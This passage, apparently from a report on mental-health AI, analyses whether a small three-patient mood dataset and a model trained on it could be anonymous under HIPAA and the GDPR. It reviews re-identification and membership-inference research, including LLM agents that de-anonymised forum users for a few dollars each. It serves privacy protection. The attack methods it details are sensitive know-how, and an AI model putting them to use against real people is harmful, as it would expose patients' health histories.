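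Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that it keeps the existing definition of personal data. It also adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament could not start until Parliament had agreed its own position. Its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, according to *Ranking* (2026) by the campaign group noyb. Until the two institutions agree, the existing definition and the SRB ruling remain the law.

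### PEARL under HIPAA

HIPAA may never have applied to PEARL, but the law's tests still show what "anonymized" could mean to an American developer. Siddhant says the dataset contains no identifying information but does not describe how it was removed or name an expert who checked the result.

PEARL has a field called "time", but Siddhant does not give its format. If the field contains calendar months, the dataset fails Safe Harbor. Keeping only the year would satisfy the rule but make much of the dataset unusable, because it would remove the order of a patient's 12 entries for a year. HARBOR's tests of predictions one and three months ahead depend on that order.

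Numbering the months from 1 to 48 would probably solve the problem, because it preserves their order without giving dates. Anyone who learned when collection began could still work out the dates. The patient-based test also requires a way to tell the three patients apart, and a random code for each would be acceptable.

The location field also needs checking, because Siddhant describes it in the feature list as location entropy, but the instructions given to the language models call it "location". The Safe Harbor list includes town names but not a number describing how widely someone moves around.

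With these changes, PEARL could plausibly meet Safe Harbor despite having only three patients. The remaining obstacles would be the rule on other unique identifying characteristics and the actual-knowledge condition. For example, the release would not meet Safe Harbor if the developer knew that a patient had published the same readings under their own name.

Expert Determination could allow calendar months to stay in the data, but this would be difficult for a public release because the anticipated recipients would include anyone with internet access. Laboratory results and step counts rarely appear in public beside a person's name, which lowers the risk, but four years of them form a much more distinctive pattern than a single reading. An expert might reasonably approve access for a few named researchers but not a public download.

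### PEARL under the GDPR

Siddhant does not say where the patients live, so it is unclear whether the GDPR applies. If it does, PEARL's data clearly relate to individuals, because they describe the health and behaviour of three people. Whether those people are identifiable depends on who holds the data and what other information they have.

If MainCharacter.AI kept the original files or a key linking codes to names, PEARL is personal data for the company, whatever it removed from the research copy. The licensed provider who validated the mood ratings may also be able to recognise the patients' histories. Device makers, laboratories, clinics and banks could hold some of the same information alongside the patients' names, and friends and relatives may know who took part. A public release would give all of them, as well as strangers, access to the dataset. Their ability to identify a patient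 could make the data personal for MainCharacter.AI even if it had deleted its own key.

PEARL clearly fails No Record Isolation. Each patient's record has 48 months of 15 measurements and a mood score, or up to 768 values, and is unique unless another patient's record matches it on every value. Failing this test does not by itself make the data personal, as the cinema survey shows, but PEARL's measurements are easier to connect to a person than opinions about films.

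PEARL probably fails No Linkage as well. The draft suggests that records of a bodily state might pass if the state varies over time and the dataset covers many patients. Blood glucose varies, but PEARL has only three patients and combines glucose with information that apps, medical records and bank accounts also contain. Someone with a patient's monthly weights or step counts might match them to PEARL and learn everything else in that patient's record. How often such matches succeed is a technical question, and a contextual assessment would also have to cover who holds such data and could attempt a match.

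The No Inference criterion is the most serious problem because a successful match would reveal a named person's depression scores and any months of severe illness. Comparing the data with and without a person's record also gives a clear answer. Removing one patient from a summary of 10,000 barely changes it, but removing one of PEARL's three patients deletes a third of the data, including all 48 months of that patient's history, which the other two patients' records cannot supply.

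A small group of records can reveal information about a person even if none can be matched to them. If only three records could belong to someone, anyone who knows that person took part has a one-in-three chance of picking the right record at random. If all three show severe depression, they also learn that the person has had severe depression, without identifying the person's record.

A public, month-by-month version of PEARL would therefore be very hard to defend as anonymous under the GDPR, even if it passed Safe Harbor. Controlled access would be easier to defend. The records might be anonymous to an independent researcher who worked with them on a secure system, had no readings to compare them with and could not pass them on. MainCharacter.AI would still have to treat its own copy as personal data if it could identify the patients.

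## How records spanning years can be traced back to a person

Re-identifying a patient means matching a record without a name to information about a named person. Privacy researchers call anyone who tries this an attacker, even if they are only testing a dataset. Each extra month in a record gives the attacker another way to tell patients apart.

### Counting the people who match

Suppose an attacker knows several facts about someone and looks for records that fit them all. If the facts are independent, the expected number of other people who also fit is:

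(N − 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the number of people the record could belong to, and each p is the probability that a randomly chosen person matches the record on one particular fact.

Take one million people and divide their monthly step counts into ten equally common bands. An attacker who knows someone's band for one month has about 100,000 other candidates. Each further independent month divides that number by ten, so six months leave about one:

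999,999 × (1/10)⁶ ≈ 1

That figure is an average, and the actual number of other people who match may be zero or several. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, give the chance that nobody else matches as (1 − p)^(N−1), where p is the probability that a person matches on everything the attacker knows and N is the population size. For six months of step bands, that chance is 37%. An attacker who chose at random among everyone who matched would be right 63% of the time, and a seventh month of data would raise that to 95%.

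The chance of singling someone out depends heavily on N, the number of people a record could belong to. For someone who knows that a friend was one of PEARL's three patients, N is 3. If step counts varied as much among those three as in the example, one month's step-count band would single out the friend 81% of the time.

Real months are not independent, because people who walk a lot in March usually walk a lot in April. Suppose that 70% of people stay in the same band from one month to the next, and that the rest are equally likely to move to any of the other nine. The number of matches then depends on how often the person changed band during the six months:

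| Changes of band in six months | Expected other matches among one million people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,807 |
| 1 | 800 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 2 |

A person with steady habits has the same pattern as thousands of others, but someone whose step count falls sharply for two months and then recovers has changed band twice and shares that pattern with only 38 others. Depression and mania often change how much people move and sleep, so the patients whose records are most useful for mood research may also be the easiest to identify.

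Measurements taken in the same month also overlap. An attacker who knows a person's weight already knows a good deal about their body fat, and PHQ-9 totals tend to rise and fall with GAD-7 totals, so PEARL's 15 measurements provide far fewer than 15 independent facts. But stable habits can also help an attacker use data from one year to look for the same person's record in another.

### Demographic facts and k-anonymity

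The best-known re-identification involved insurance claims covering 135,000 patients, which a Massachusetts state agency released in the 1990s. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and found the state governor's record using only date of birth, postcode and sex.

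Rocher and colleagues later calculated that her match had a 77% chance of being correct, since another resident might have shared all three details. Knowing that the governor had five children would have raised the chance to 99.8%. They also estimated that 15 demographic facts would make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

Rocher and colleagues tested some companies' claim that incomplete datasets protect people because a matching record might belong to someone outside the dataset. They trained a statistical model on 1% samples of US census data to estimate how likely a record was to be unique in the whole population. When the model put the chance above 95%, it was wrong about 5% of the time, so an attacker could use such a model to judge which matches to trust.

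Sweeney later developed k-anonymity as a defence. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of values that an attacker might know appears in at least k records. With k = 10, at least ten records match what the attacker knows, so the chance of picking the right one is at most one in ten. Hospitals can achieve this by, for example, replacing exact ages with ten-year bands and removing unusual records.

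This works for a few attributes but fails as their number grows. Suppose a developer reduces each month's step count to "high" or "low". Over 48 months there are 2⁴⁸ possible sequences, or about 281 trillion, far more than there are people. Correlation makes some sequences much more common than others, but anyone with an unusual history will still have a sequence that no one else shares. PEARL has three patients, so k cannot exceed three, and it would reach three only if all of them had identical values in every month.

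### Location and activity

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone location records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the approximate area, and four of a person's records were enough to single them out in 95% of cases.

El Emam argued that figures like this came from datasets that were too small, and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested this objection on three months of data from one million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, and a model based on the same data estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. El Emam's method, applied to the data from the million people,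 predicted that two points would single out 30% of them, but the true figure was about 70%.

The result still varies from place to place. In Shenzhen, China, four points singled out about 75% of people, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. PEARL's location entropy is much less revealing than any of these datasets, because it is a single monthly number that doesn't identify any places.

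Activity data are closer to what PEARL contains. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used a week of readings from 14,451 people who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a US health survey. The team trained a model on each person's readings from Monday to Wednesday, then asked it to match the readings from Thursday and Friday to the right person. The imagined attacker was an employer with data from a staff wellness programme. Among the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey, the success rates were:

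| What the attacker knew | Adults correctly matched |
|---|---|
| Six demographic facts | 81% |
| Activity every 20 minutes | 6% |
| Daily activity totals | 0.2% |
| Activity every 20 minutes, age and sex | 32% |
| Activity every 20 minutes and six demographic facts | 95% |
| Daily activity totals and six demographic facts | 87% |

Most of the 95% came from the demographic facts, which included income, education and country of birth. PEARL has no such fields, and its monthly step counts are coarser than daily totals, so its activity data might seem harmless.

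However, Na and colleagues gave their attacker a difficult task, because the known readings and the target readings came from different days. A partner who can open a patient's fitness app may see the same monthly averages that the patient gave to PEARL. The partner could then match the two copies without machine learning, and averaging by month would not prevent this.

### Wearables, body signals and voices

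Recent studies use much more detailed signals. Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025), in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, used wrist sensors that recorded movement 80 times a second for up to seven days. From data on 15,000 people, they built a "fingerprint" of how each person walks. Their best model ranked the right person in the top 1% of candidates 96% of the time. The top 1% of 15,000 people is 150 candidates, so a fingerprint like this narrows the search, but identifying the person usually takes other information.

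Phone use is distinctive as well. In *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), the best method re-identified about 22% of 262 people based on which apps they used, when they used them and how they switched between them. Random guessing would have succeeded about 0.4% of the time. The times of use alone were enough to identify about 14%.

An identification method that works in a small group may be less accurate in a large one, because more people will resemble the person sought. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a way to forecast this decline. In their example, a method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would be right about 21% of the time among 10,000. They note that methods based on location or images have worked in large populations, while those based on writing style or phone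 app use have not.

An attacker also has to recognise when a person is not in the dataset. Rahmani (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, tested this with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from 109 people. The method was 85% accurate, but it wrongly identified 15.6% of unknown people as known and missed 12.8% of known people. If an attacker with these error rates checked 1,000 people, ten of whom were in a dataset, the method would recognise about nine of the ten and wrongly match about 154 others, so only about one match in 18 could be right.

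*Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026) found a similar limit for the numerical summaries that AI models make of recordings of the brain's electrical activity. An attacker who already had reference recordings from the same people could use the summaries to work out whose recording it was, but the tests did not show that anyone could identify people without those references.

Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, list studies that recognised people from wearable heart and pulse signals with 56% to 97% accuracy, and one that did so from continuous glucose monitors with 87% accuracy. They call this "pseudo-reidentification", because recognising a pattern does not by itself reveal a person's name. Glucose monitors take readings throughout the day, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how well PEARL's single monthly value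 could identify someone.

Voice recordings are harder to disguise. According to the scaling-law study, newer methods can identify people from their speech even when the attacker's sample differs from the one in the dataset. Anyone who knows a participant in a project like PRIORI might also recognise the voice. Developers can reduce this risk by sharing only measurements such as pauses and speech rate, but then other researchers cannot look for signs of mood that the original team did not measure.

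### Clinical notes and language models as attackers

Before sharing clinical notes, hospitals usually run software that searches for names, dates and other identifiers. This software can miss many of them in a new setting. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while older tools that look words up in dictionaries found 97%.

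Even software that finds 97% of names leaves 30 in every thousand. Developers may also overestimate their software's success, because they measure it against notes in which people have marked the identifiers by hand, and those people miss some too. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model with instructions tailored to the hospital found identifiers that both the software and the human markers had missed. Removing more text can also remove clinical information, and *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) measures this loss when language models remove the identifiers.

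A note without identifiers still contains details of a person's life, and language models can now use them to search the web for that person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn. They removed the direct identifiers and gave AI agents a summary of what each person had written. The agents correctly named 226 people (67%), wrongly named 25 and mostly gave no answer for the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

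Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to identify than most, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide their identity. In a more realistic second test, the agents tried to identify scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agents identified nine, got two wrong and did not name the rest. The team had to judge these matches by hand and could not fully confirm them.

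Neither test used health records, and few patients leave a public trail as clear as a scientist's publications. But a therapy transcript may mention a person's job, a divorce and the town where they grew up. A human investigator could follow the same clues. The main change is that a search that might have taken hours now costs a few dollars. Developers should reassess old transcripts if they relied on the effort of such a search to protect them.

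### From a unique record to a named patient

None of these studies put a name to a psychiatric patient's record. Most either tested whether a method could match two sets of data from people whose identities the researchers already knew, or counted how many records were unique. A real attacker also needs named information that overlaps with the dataset and is accurate enough to match despite typing errors and differences in timing, as well as a way to check the match.

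Sceptics point out that successful attacks on properly protected data are rare. El Emam and colleagues searched for attacks published up to October 2010 and found 14, only six of them on health data. The attackers re-identified about 26% of records on average, but in 12 of the 14 cases the data did not meet existing de-identification standards. The governor's record, for example, still had his full date of birth and postcode. Only one attack was on health data that met the HIPAA standard, and it re-identified two of 15,000 people, or 0.013%. More recently, Hallaj and colleagues described the likelihood of re-identification by outsiders as minimal.

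This evidence counts against the idea that removing names never works. But it only weakly supports releasing years of measurements, because the reassuring figure comes from a single test, carried out before most people owned a wearable.

The lack of known attacks is also hard to interpret. Researchers may not publish failed attempts, and malicious attackers who succeed have no wish to reveal it. El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find borrowers in a cancer registry.

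A stranger would struggle to name any of PEARL's patients, but someone who already has a few months of a patient's readings could probably find that patient's record. Siddhant adds, probably to show diversity, that the patients differ in gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic background. This detail also makes the three patients easier to tell apart, since weight and body fat together strongly hint at someone's sex.

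Developers can estimate the risk of re-identification before releasing data. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a test on insurance claims prepared for a public competition. In each of 10,000 attempts, a program chose a random patient from the insurer's wider population, without knowing whether that patient was in the competition data, and tried to find the patient's record using a limited set of background facts. The program's success rate gave a more realistic estimate of the risk than a count of unique records. Siddhant does not report a test of this kind.

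### Coarser values and shifted dates

The simplest protection is to publish less detail. In the activity study, replacing 20-minute readings with daily totals made matching almost impossible from activity data alone, but helped little when the attacker also knew the six demographic facts. Farzanehfar and colleagues cite similar findings for location data, where using larger areas and longer periods reduces the risk only slowly.

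Coarser values also hide the changes that a mood score depends on. If a developer records sleep in two-hour bands, a fall from seven and a half hours to six and a half can go unrecorded.

Deleting values is another option, and Siddhant's tests with missing data give a rough idea of how much accuracy this would lose. When Siddhant removed 10% of the values at random and filled the gaps with the best statistical method, HARBOR's accuracy was 70%, about the same as with complete data. With 40% removed, accuracy was 61%, but each patient's record would still hold about 432 real measurements, easily enough to make it unique.

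Researchers can also shift dates. *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures* describes a plan to randomise the start date of each participant's recording and move the time stamps by a small random amount. This keeps events in order, but an attacker no longer knows which part of the record corresponds to, say, last January to June.

A six-month sequence could start at 43 places in a 48-month record, so in the earlier example with independent months, the attacker would expect about 43 other matches among a million people instead of one. Two more months of information would bring the number back below one. Shifting dates also prevents researchers from studying the effects of seasons, which matter in some mood disorders. In PEARL, it might not even hide the season, because vitamin D levels tend to rise in summer.

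Software can try to strip raw body signals of what identifies a person while keeping what matters for diagnosis. *REAN* (2026) alters ECGs in this way, and reduced a re-identification score from 0.964 to chance level with no statistically significant loss in detecting abnormal heart rhythms. This result may not hold for other signals, since the study of brain recordings found no defence that protected privacy while keeping its data useful.

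### Differential privacy

The methods above rely on guesses about what an attacker knows. Differential privacy avoids this by adding random noise to published results and limiting how much any one person's data can affect them.

Let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into a result, such as an average with noise added. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

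Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, a result can be at most about 1.65 times as likely with a patient's data as with someone else's data in their place. An attacker who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient was in the dataset could raise that estimate to 62% at most, whatever else the attacker knew.

Repeated releases weaken the guarantee. Suppose a clinic publishes a new result about the same patients every month for four years, each with fresh noise and ε = 0.5. The probability of seeing the whole series is the product of the monthly probabilities, so the limits multiply:

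e^0.5 × e^0.5 × … (48 times) = e^(48 × 0.5) = e^24 ≈ 26 billion

Under basic composition, the total ε for a series of reports is the sum of their separate values, so 48 monthly reports at ε = 0.5 have a total of 24. With that total, the reports could multiply an attacker's odds by up to e^24, or about 26 billion, which is enough to turn a one-in-a-million suspicion into more than 99.99% certainty. This is a worst case, and the real leak may be much smaller, but the guarantee itself offers almost no protection. A vendor that advertises ε = 0.5 for its monthly reports should therefore also state the total.

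The clinic could keep the total at 1 by using ε = 1/48 each month, at the price of more noise. Suppose it publishes the patients' average PHQ-9 total, which can range from 0 to 27. Changing one of n patients' answers can move the average by at most 27/n points, and a standard method adds noise with an average size of 27/(nε):

| Number of patients | Average noise at ε = 0.5 a month (total 24) | Average noise at ε = 1/48 a month (total 1) |
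|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.005 points | 0.13 points |
| 100 | 0.54 points | 13 points |
| 3 | 18 points | 432 points |

A large health system can publish useful averages under the stricter limit, but for an average over three patients, even the weak monthly guarantee requires noise two-thirds as large as the scale's full range.

### Synthetic data and secure research environments

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a model that has learned the patterns in real ones. If the developer trains that model with differential privacy, the privacy loss occurs only once, during training. Other researchers can then analyse the artificial records as often as they like without increasing ε. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) argues that this approach makes it possible to publish behavioural health data that are still useful. It also notes that confidentiality agreements prevented TemPredict,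 a large study of wearable rings, from sharing its raw data.

Artificial records made without a guarantee of this kind can be nearly identical to real people's records. The noise added to provide the guarantee tends to blur rare patterns first, and in mood data these may include the months of mania. Neither kind of artificial record would work for PEARL, because three patients are too few to show what patients have in common.

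A secure research environment leaves the values largely intact and controls who can use them. All of Us, a US government research programme, holds Fitbit data from 59,018 people alongside health records, genetic data and surveys, according to *The All of Us Research Program’s wearables dataset*. *Comparative analysis of fatigue and mental health* says that before researchers get access, their institution must sign an agreement, and they must verify their identity, complete training and accept a code of conduct that forbids re-identification. They then work on the programme's own platform.

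The programme still removes some information, including patients' free-text answers, detailed locations and causes of death. Without causes of death, a researcher could not use the data to train a score that predicts suicide. Access controls also depend on people keeping their promises and make it slower for outsiders to check published results.

Controlled access would suit PEARL better than the other protections. Researchers could repeat Siddhant's tests on the exact monthly values, and MainCharacter.AI could turn away anyone who knew the patients and check results before they left the system.

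## What a trained model can reveal about its patients

A secure environment can stop researchers from copying PEARL's records, but a model trained on those records may still reveal something about the patients once a developer sells it or puts it online.

### Memorisation and two kinds of attack

A model memorises a record when its output for that record depends on whether the record was in its training data, even if the model doesn't contain a copy. Training on months of a patient's data adjusts the model's parameters, which can make its predictions for those months unusually confident. Researchers measure memorisation by training many models, some with the record and some without, and comparing their outputs for it.

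Membership inference aims to tell whether a person was in the training set. An attacker enters what they know about the person and checks whether the model responds more confidently than it would for someone who was not in the training set. In attribute inference, the attacker supplies some of a patient's details and uses the model to guess another, such as a diagnosis.

Any competent model can infer probable depression from a high PHQ-9 total. Correct guesses therefore count as a leak only if the model is more accurate for patients in its training data than for similar patients outside it.

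Researchers often summarise a membership attack by its advantage:

attack advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

Suppose an attacker tests 100 patients who were in the training set and 100 who were not, and labels 60 of the first group and 20 of the second as members. The advantage is 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

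An attack with a low advantage can still cause serious harm. One that correctly identifies five of the 100 members and never mislabels a non-member has an advantage of only 0.05, but it exposes those five with certainty. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, often 1%. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) connects this practice to the GDPR's test of whether someone is reasonably likely to single a person out.

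In Siddhant's results, HARBOR gave the exact score in 69% of test months from patients in its training data and 56% of those from new patients. An attacker with one month of someone's readings and the correct score could guess "member" whenever HARBOR got the score right, for an advantage of roughly 0.69 − 0.56 = 0.13. An attacker with 48 months could instead guess "member" if HARBOR got at least 30 right. If the months were independent, this would catch about 87% of members and mislabel about 22% of others, for an advantage of 0.65. The true figure would be lower, because a patient's months resemble each other and part of the 13-point gap may come from harder test months.

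### When membership reveals a diagnosis

An attacker who already has 48 months of someone's mood scores would learn little from finding out that the person was in the training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that membership inference attacks threaten privacy only when they reveal something new, and that membership reveals nothing if the training data cover the whole population. By that standard, knowing that someone was among Foresight's 57 million patients reveals almost nothing, while knowing that they were among the 5,044 in the Dutch team's data reveals that they were treated at a mental health institution.

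Small datasets raise the risk because each patient has more influence on the model and an unusual patient has fewer similar patients in the data. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) raises this concern about mental health data. A model trained on few examples is also more likely to overfit, fitting its training records so closely that it does noticeably worse on new ones, and attackers exploit that difference in performance.

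Repeated passes through the same data give the model more chances to fit each record. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* reports that leakage grows with the number of passes and the size of the model. Preventing overfitting helps, but *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* cites evidence that language models can memorise text, especially rare text, even without overfitting.

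### Tests on health records and clinical notes

How much a model leaks depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that generates sequences of medical codes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified US hospital records. The team removed any codes directly related to a sensitive condition from part of a patient's record, gave the model what remained, and checked whether it still generated that condition.

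When given only demographic facts, the model never predicted a mental health condition often enough to cross the team's threshold. When given the first 50 codes of a record, it crossed the threshold for 202 patients and was right about 72% of them. Many of these predictions may have been sound medical inference. Others were harder to explain, such as a prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little more than a history of falls. A membership attack showed no statistically significant difference between patients inside and outside the training set.

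The team was most concerned about patients with rare diagnoses. Two of the diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data produced worrying results: a mild manic episode, and dependence on sedatives or anti-anxiety drugs. The team also advised extra caution for patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the dataset and are easier to identify.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) also found weak leakage. The researchers tested a language model that answers questions about MIMIC-IV patients, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that were not in it. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attack correctly identified 13.3% of the training pairs, an advantage of about 0.03. Rewording the questions and answers made almost no difference, so an attacker would not need the exact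 text.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found much more. They trained an open language model with three passes through 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The notes still identified the patients, all of whom had at least one sensitive diagnosis. They then gave the model some facts about a patient, had it write a clinical note, and checked whether the note disclosed the diagnosis.

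The table gives the AUC for three psychiatric diagnoses. The AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random patient with the diagnosis above a random patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. The team calculated it only from notes that mentioned the diagnosis.

| What the tester knew | Depression | PTSD | Bipolar disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts, such as age and occupation | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
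| Public facts and name | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Public facts, name and some medication | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Name, birth date and details of the latest appointment | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

The last row requires only a birth date and details that appear in many appointment reminders, all of which a partner or a member of the billing staff could have. When the model was given this information, 96% of the notes it generated contained text copied from the patient's real notes, on average from nearly three different visits. Across six diagnoses, the AUC was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for similar patients outside it, so age and sex alone do not explain the model's output.

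Not all of the copied text was revealing, since 36% of it was standard template wording. Removing names before training would probably have reduced the leakage. The team also studied a model without the further training that developers usually give a chatbot. The result shows that serious leakage is possible in a model trained on clinical notes but does not give a typical rate.

Averages can also hide which patients are at greatest risk. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured membership risk patient by patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They found that larger models expose more patients, and that groups underrepresented in the data, whether by disease, race, sex or insurance, are disproportionately exposed. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) notes that group size partly explains this disparity.

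Psychiatric models show a similar contrast. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that standard attacks on depression-screening models identified at most 8% of training examples at a 1% false-positive rate, while an attack aimed at borderline cases identified 31% to 38%. The weak average results of Nemecek and colleagues therefore give little reassurance to a patient with an unusual history.

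### When a patient meets the same model again

Memorisation can also affect a patient's care even when no one attacks the model. For each dataset, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (*Memorisation bias in medical AI*, 2026) trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared predictions for a patient's later records between models that had trained on that patient's earlier records and models that had not.

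Training a random forest, a common method that combines many decision trees, on a patient's earlier emergency department records significantly changed its predictions for 2.25% of later records. With logistic regression, the figure was 0.04%. But simple models are not always safer. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) points out that someone who has a logistic regression model's weights can sometimes reconstruct training data from them.

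In simulations using heart recordings, chest X-rays and other data, training on a patient's records pulled predictions towards that patient's earlier state of health. Models were therefore more likely to miss a new condition in patients whose healthy records they had trained on. Nobody has shown this for mood scores, but a similar effect could lead a model trained on years of records from a patient's stable periods to underrate a first manic episode. Hospitals could exclude such patients from scoring, but removing identities from the training data makes it difficult to tell who they are.

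### What private training prevents and costs

Developers can add noise during training to achieve differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained model. Many apply the limit to each record instead of each person. This protects longitudinal data poorly because the privacy loss adds up across a patient's entries.

In Knolle and colleagues' heart-recording models, many later predictions were still altered under record-level privacy at ε = 1. Under patient-level privacy, at most two were altered in one dataset and none in the other, even at much weaker settings. Diagnostic accuracy fell, partly because the team achieved patient-level privacy by keeping only one record per patient. That method would not work for a mood model that tracks change over time, which needs more than one record from each patient.

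How much privacy protection reduces accuracy and lengthens training depends on the method. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025), membership attacks on privately trained models that assign diagnosis codes did no better than guessing. The best private method was 8.7% more accurate than a simpler one at ε = 6, but took 38 to 49 hours to train, compared with 3 hours for a model without privacy protection. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) reports a small loss of accuracy and about four times the training time.

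These are reasonable prices for a health system with thousands of patients, but the noise would overwhelm a dataset of three, like PEARL.

### When a model is itself anonymous

A developer might argue that a model contains only parameters and so cannot be personal data. The EDPB rejected that argument in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For a model to be anonymous, two things must be very unlikely for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use:

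- that someone could extract the person's data from the model itself
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, intentionally or not

Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. They can look at how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether it used differential privacy, how the number of parameters compares with the amount of training data, and how well the model resisted attacks. Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the kind of attack tested. A public model needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use. If the developer's documents do not support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can find that it breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

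The model that Ronaghi and colleagues built would clearly fail the standard. The model that Nemecek and colleagues tested is harder to judge, because it leaked very little on average but the standard protects each individual. HARBOR has 20 billion parameters and at most 2,304 values from its patients, and Siddhant describes no attack tests. A claim that HARBOR is anonymous would have very little support.

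If a model is not anonymous, a clinic that runs it may be handling the training patients' personal data as well as its own patients'. The EDPB expects an organisation that deploys someone else's model to check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, though regulators can still act against the training. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so regulators are right to demand evidence.

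### Withdrawing after training

If one of PEARL's patients withdraws consent after HARBOR has been trained, MainCharacter.AI can delete her 48 months of data, provided it can still tell which data are hers. Deletion keeps her data out of future training but does not change the model. Under the GDPR, the original training remains lawful if her consent was valid. The EDPB's opinion concerns unlawful training, not withdrawal, but it implies that continuing to use HARBOR needs its own legal justification if the model still contains her data.

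Retraining without her data is the most reliable remedy. A hospital can refit a logistic regression cheaply, but retraining a large language model from the start is expensive. MainCharacter.AI could avoid much of that expense if it had kept a copy of HARBOR from before it added any patient data, because it would need to repeat only the later stages. It would also have to retest the model, with a third of its patient data gone.

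Approximate unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer adjusts the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on her months of data. Proving that this worked is difficult. A failed membership attack would be encouraging, but a better attack might still succeed. The EDPB mentions unlearning as a possible safeguard and says such methods "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". A filter that blocks certain answers offers less protection, because her data may remain in the model.

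If a model was trained unlawfully, European regulators can order the developer to erase the affected data or, if that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. In the United States, the FTC has required companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data. Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the 2019 Cambridge Analytica case, in which the order covered algorithms derived even partly from data the company had illegally collected from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave the photo app company Everalbum 90 days to delete the models it had built with users' data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement that the FTC had previously let offenders keep such technology.

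The FTC now seems less keen on model deletion as a remedy. Law360 reports that commissioner Mark Meador said deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he ruled nothing out. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the agency also set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing company, because the order unduly burdened AI innovation. That order did not involve deleting a model, but the same reasoning could count against deletion.

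A patient cannot trigger an FTC order just by withdrawing consent, so consent forms should state, before training begins, whether and how soon the developer will retrain the model if she withdraws.

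## US oversight of scores: medical devices and exempt decision support

Consent and privacy rules govern how a developer obtains and shares patients' data, but they do not require the score to be accurate. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is mainly responsible for checking accuracy. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and most mood and risk scores for clinicians meet this definition.

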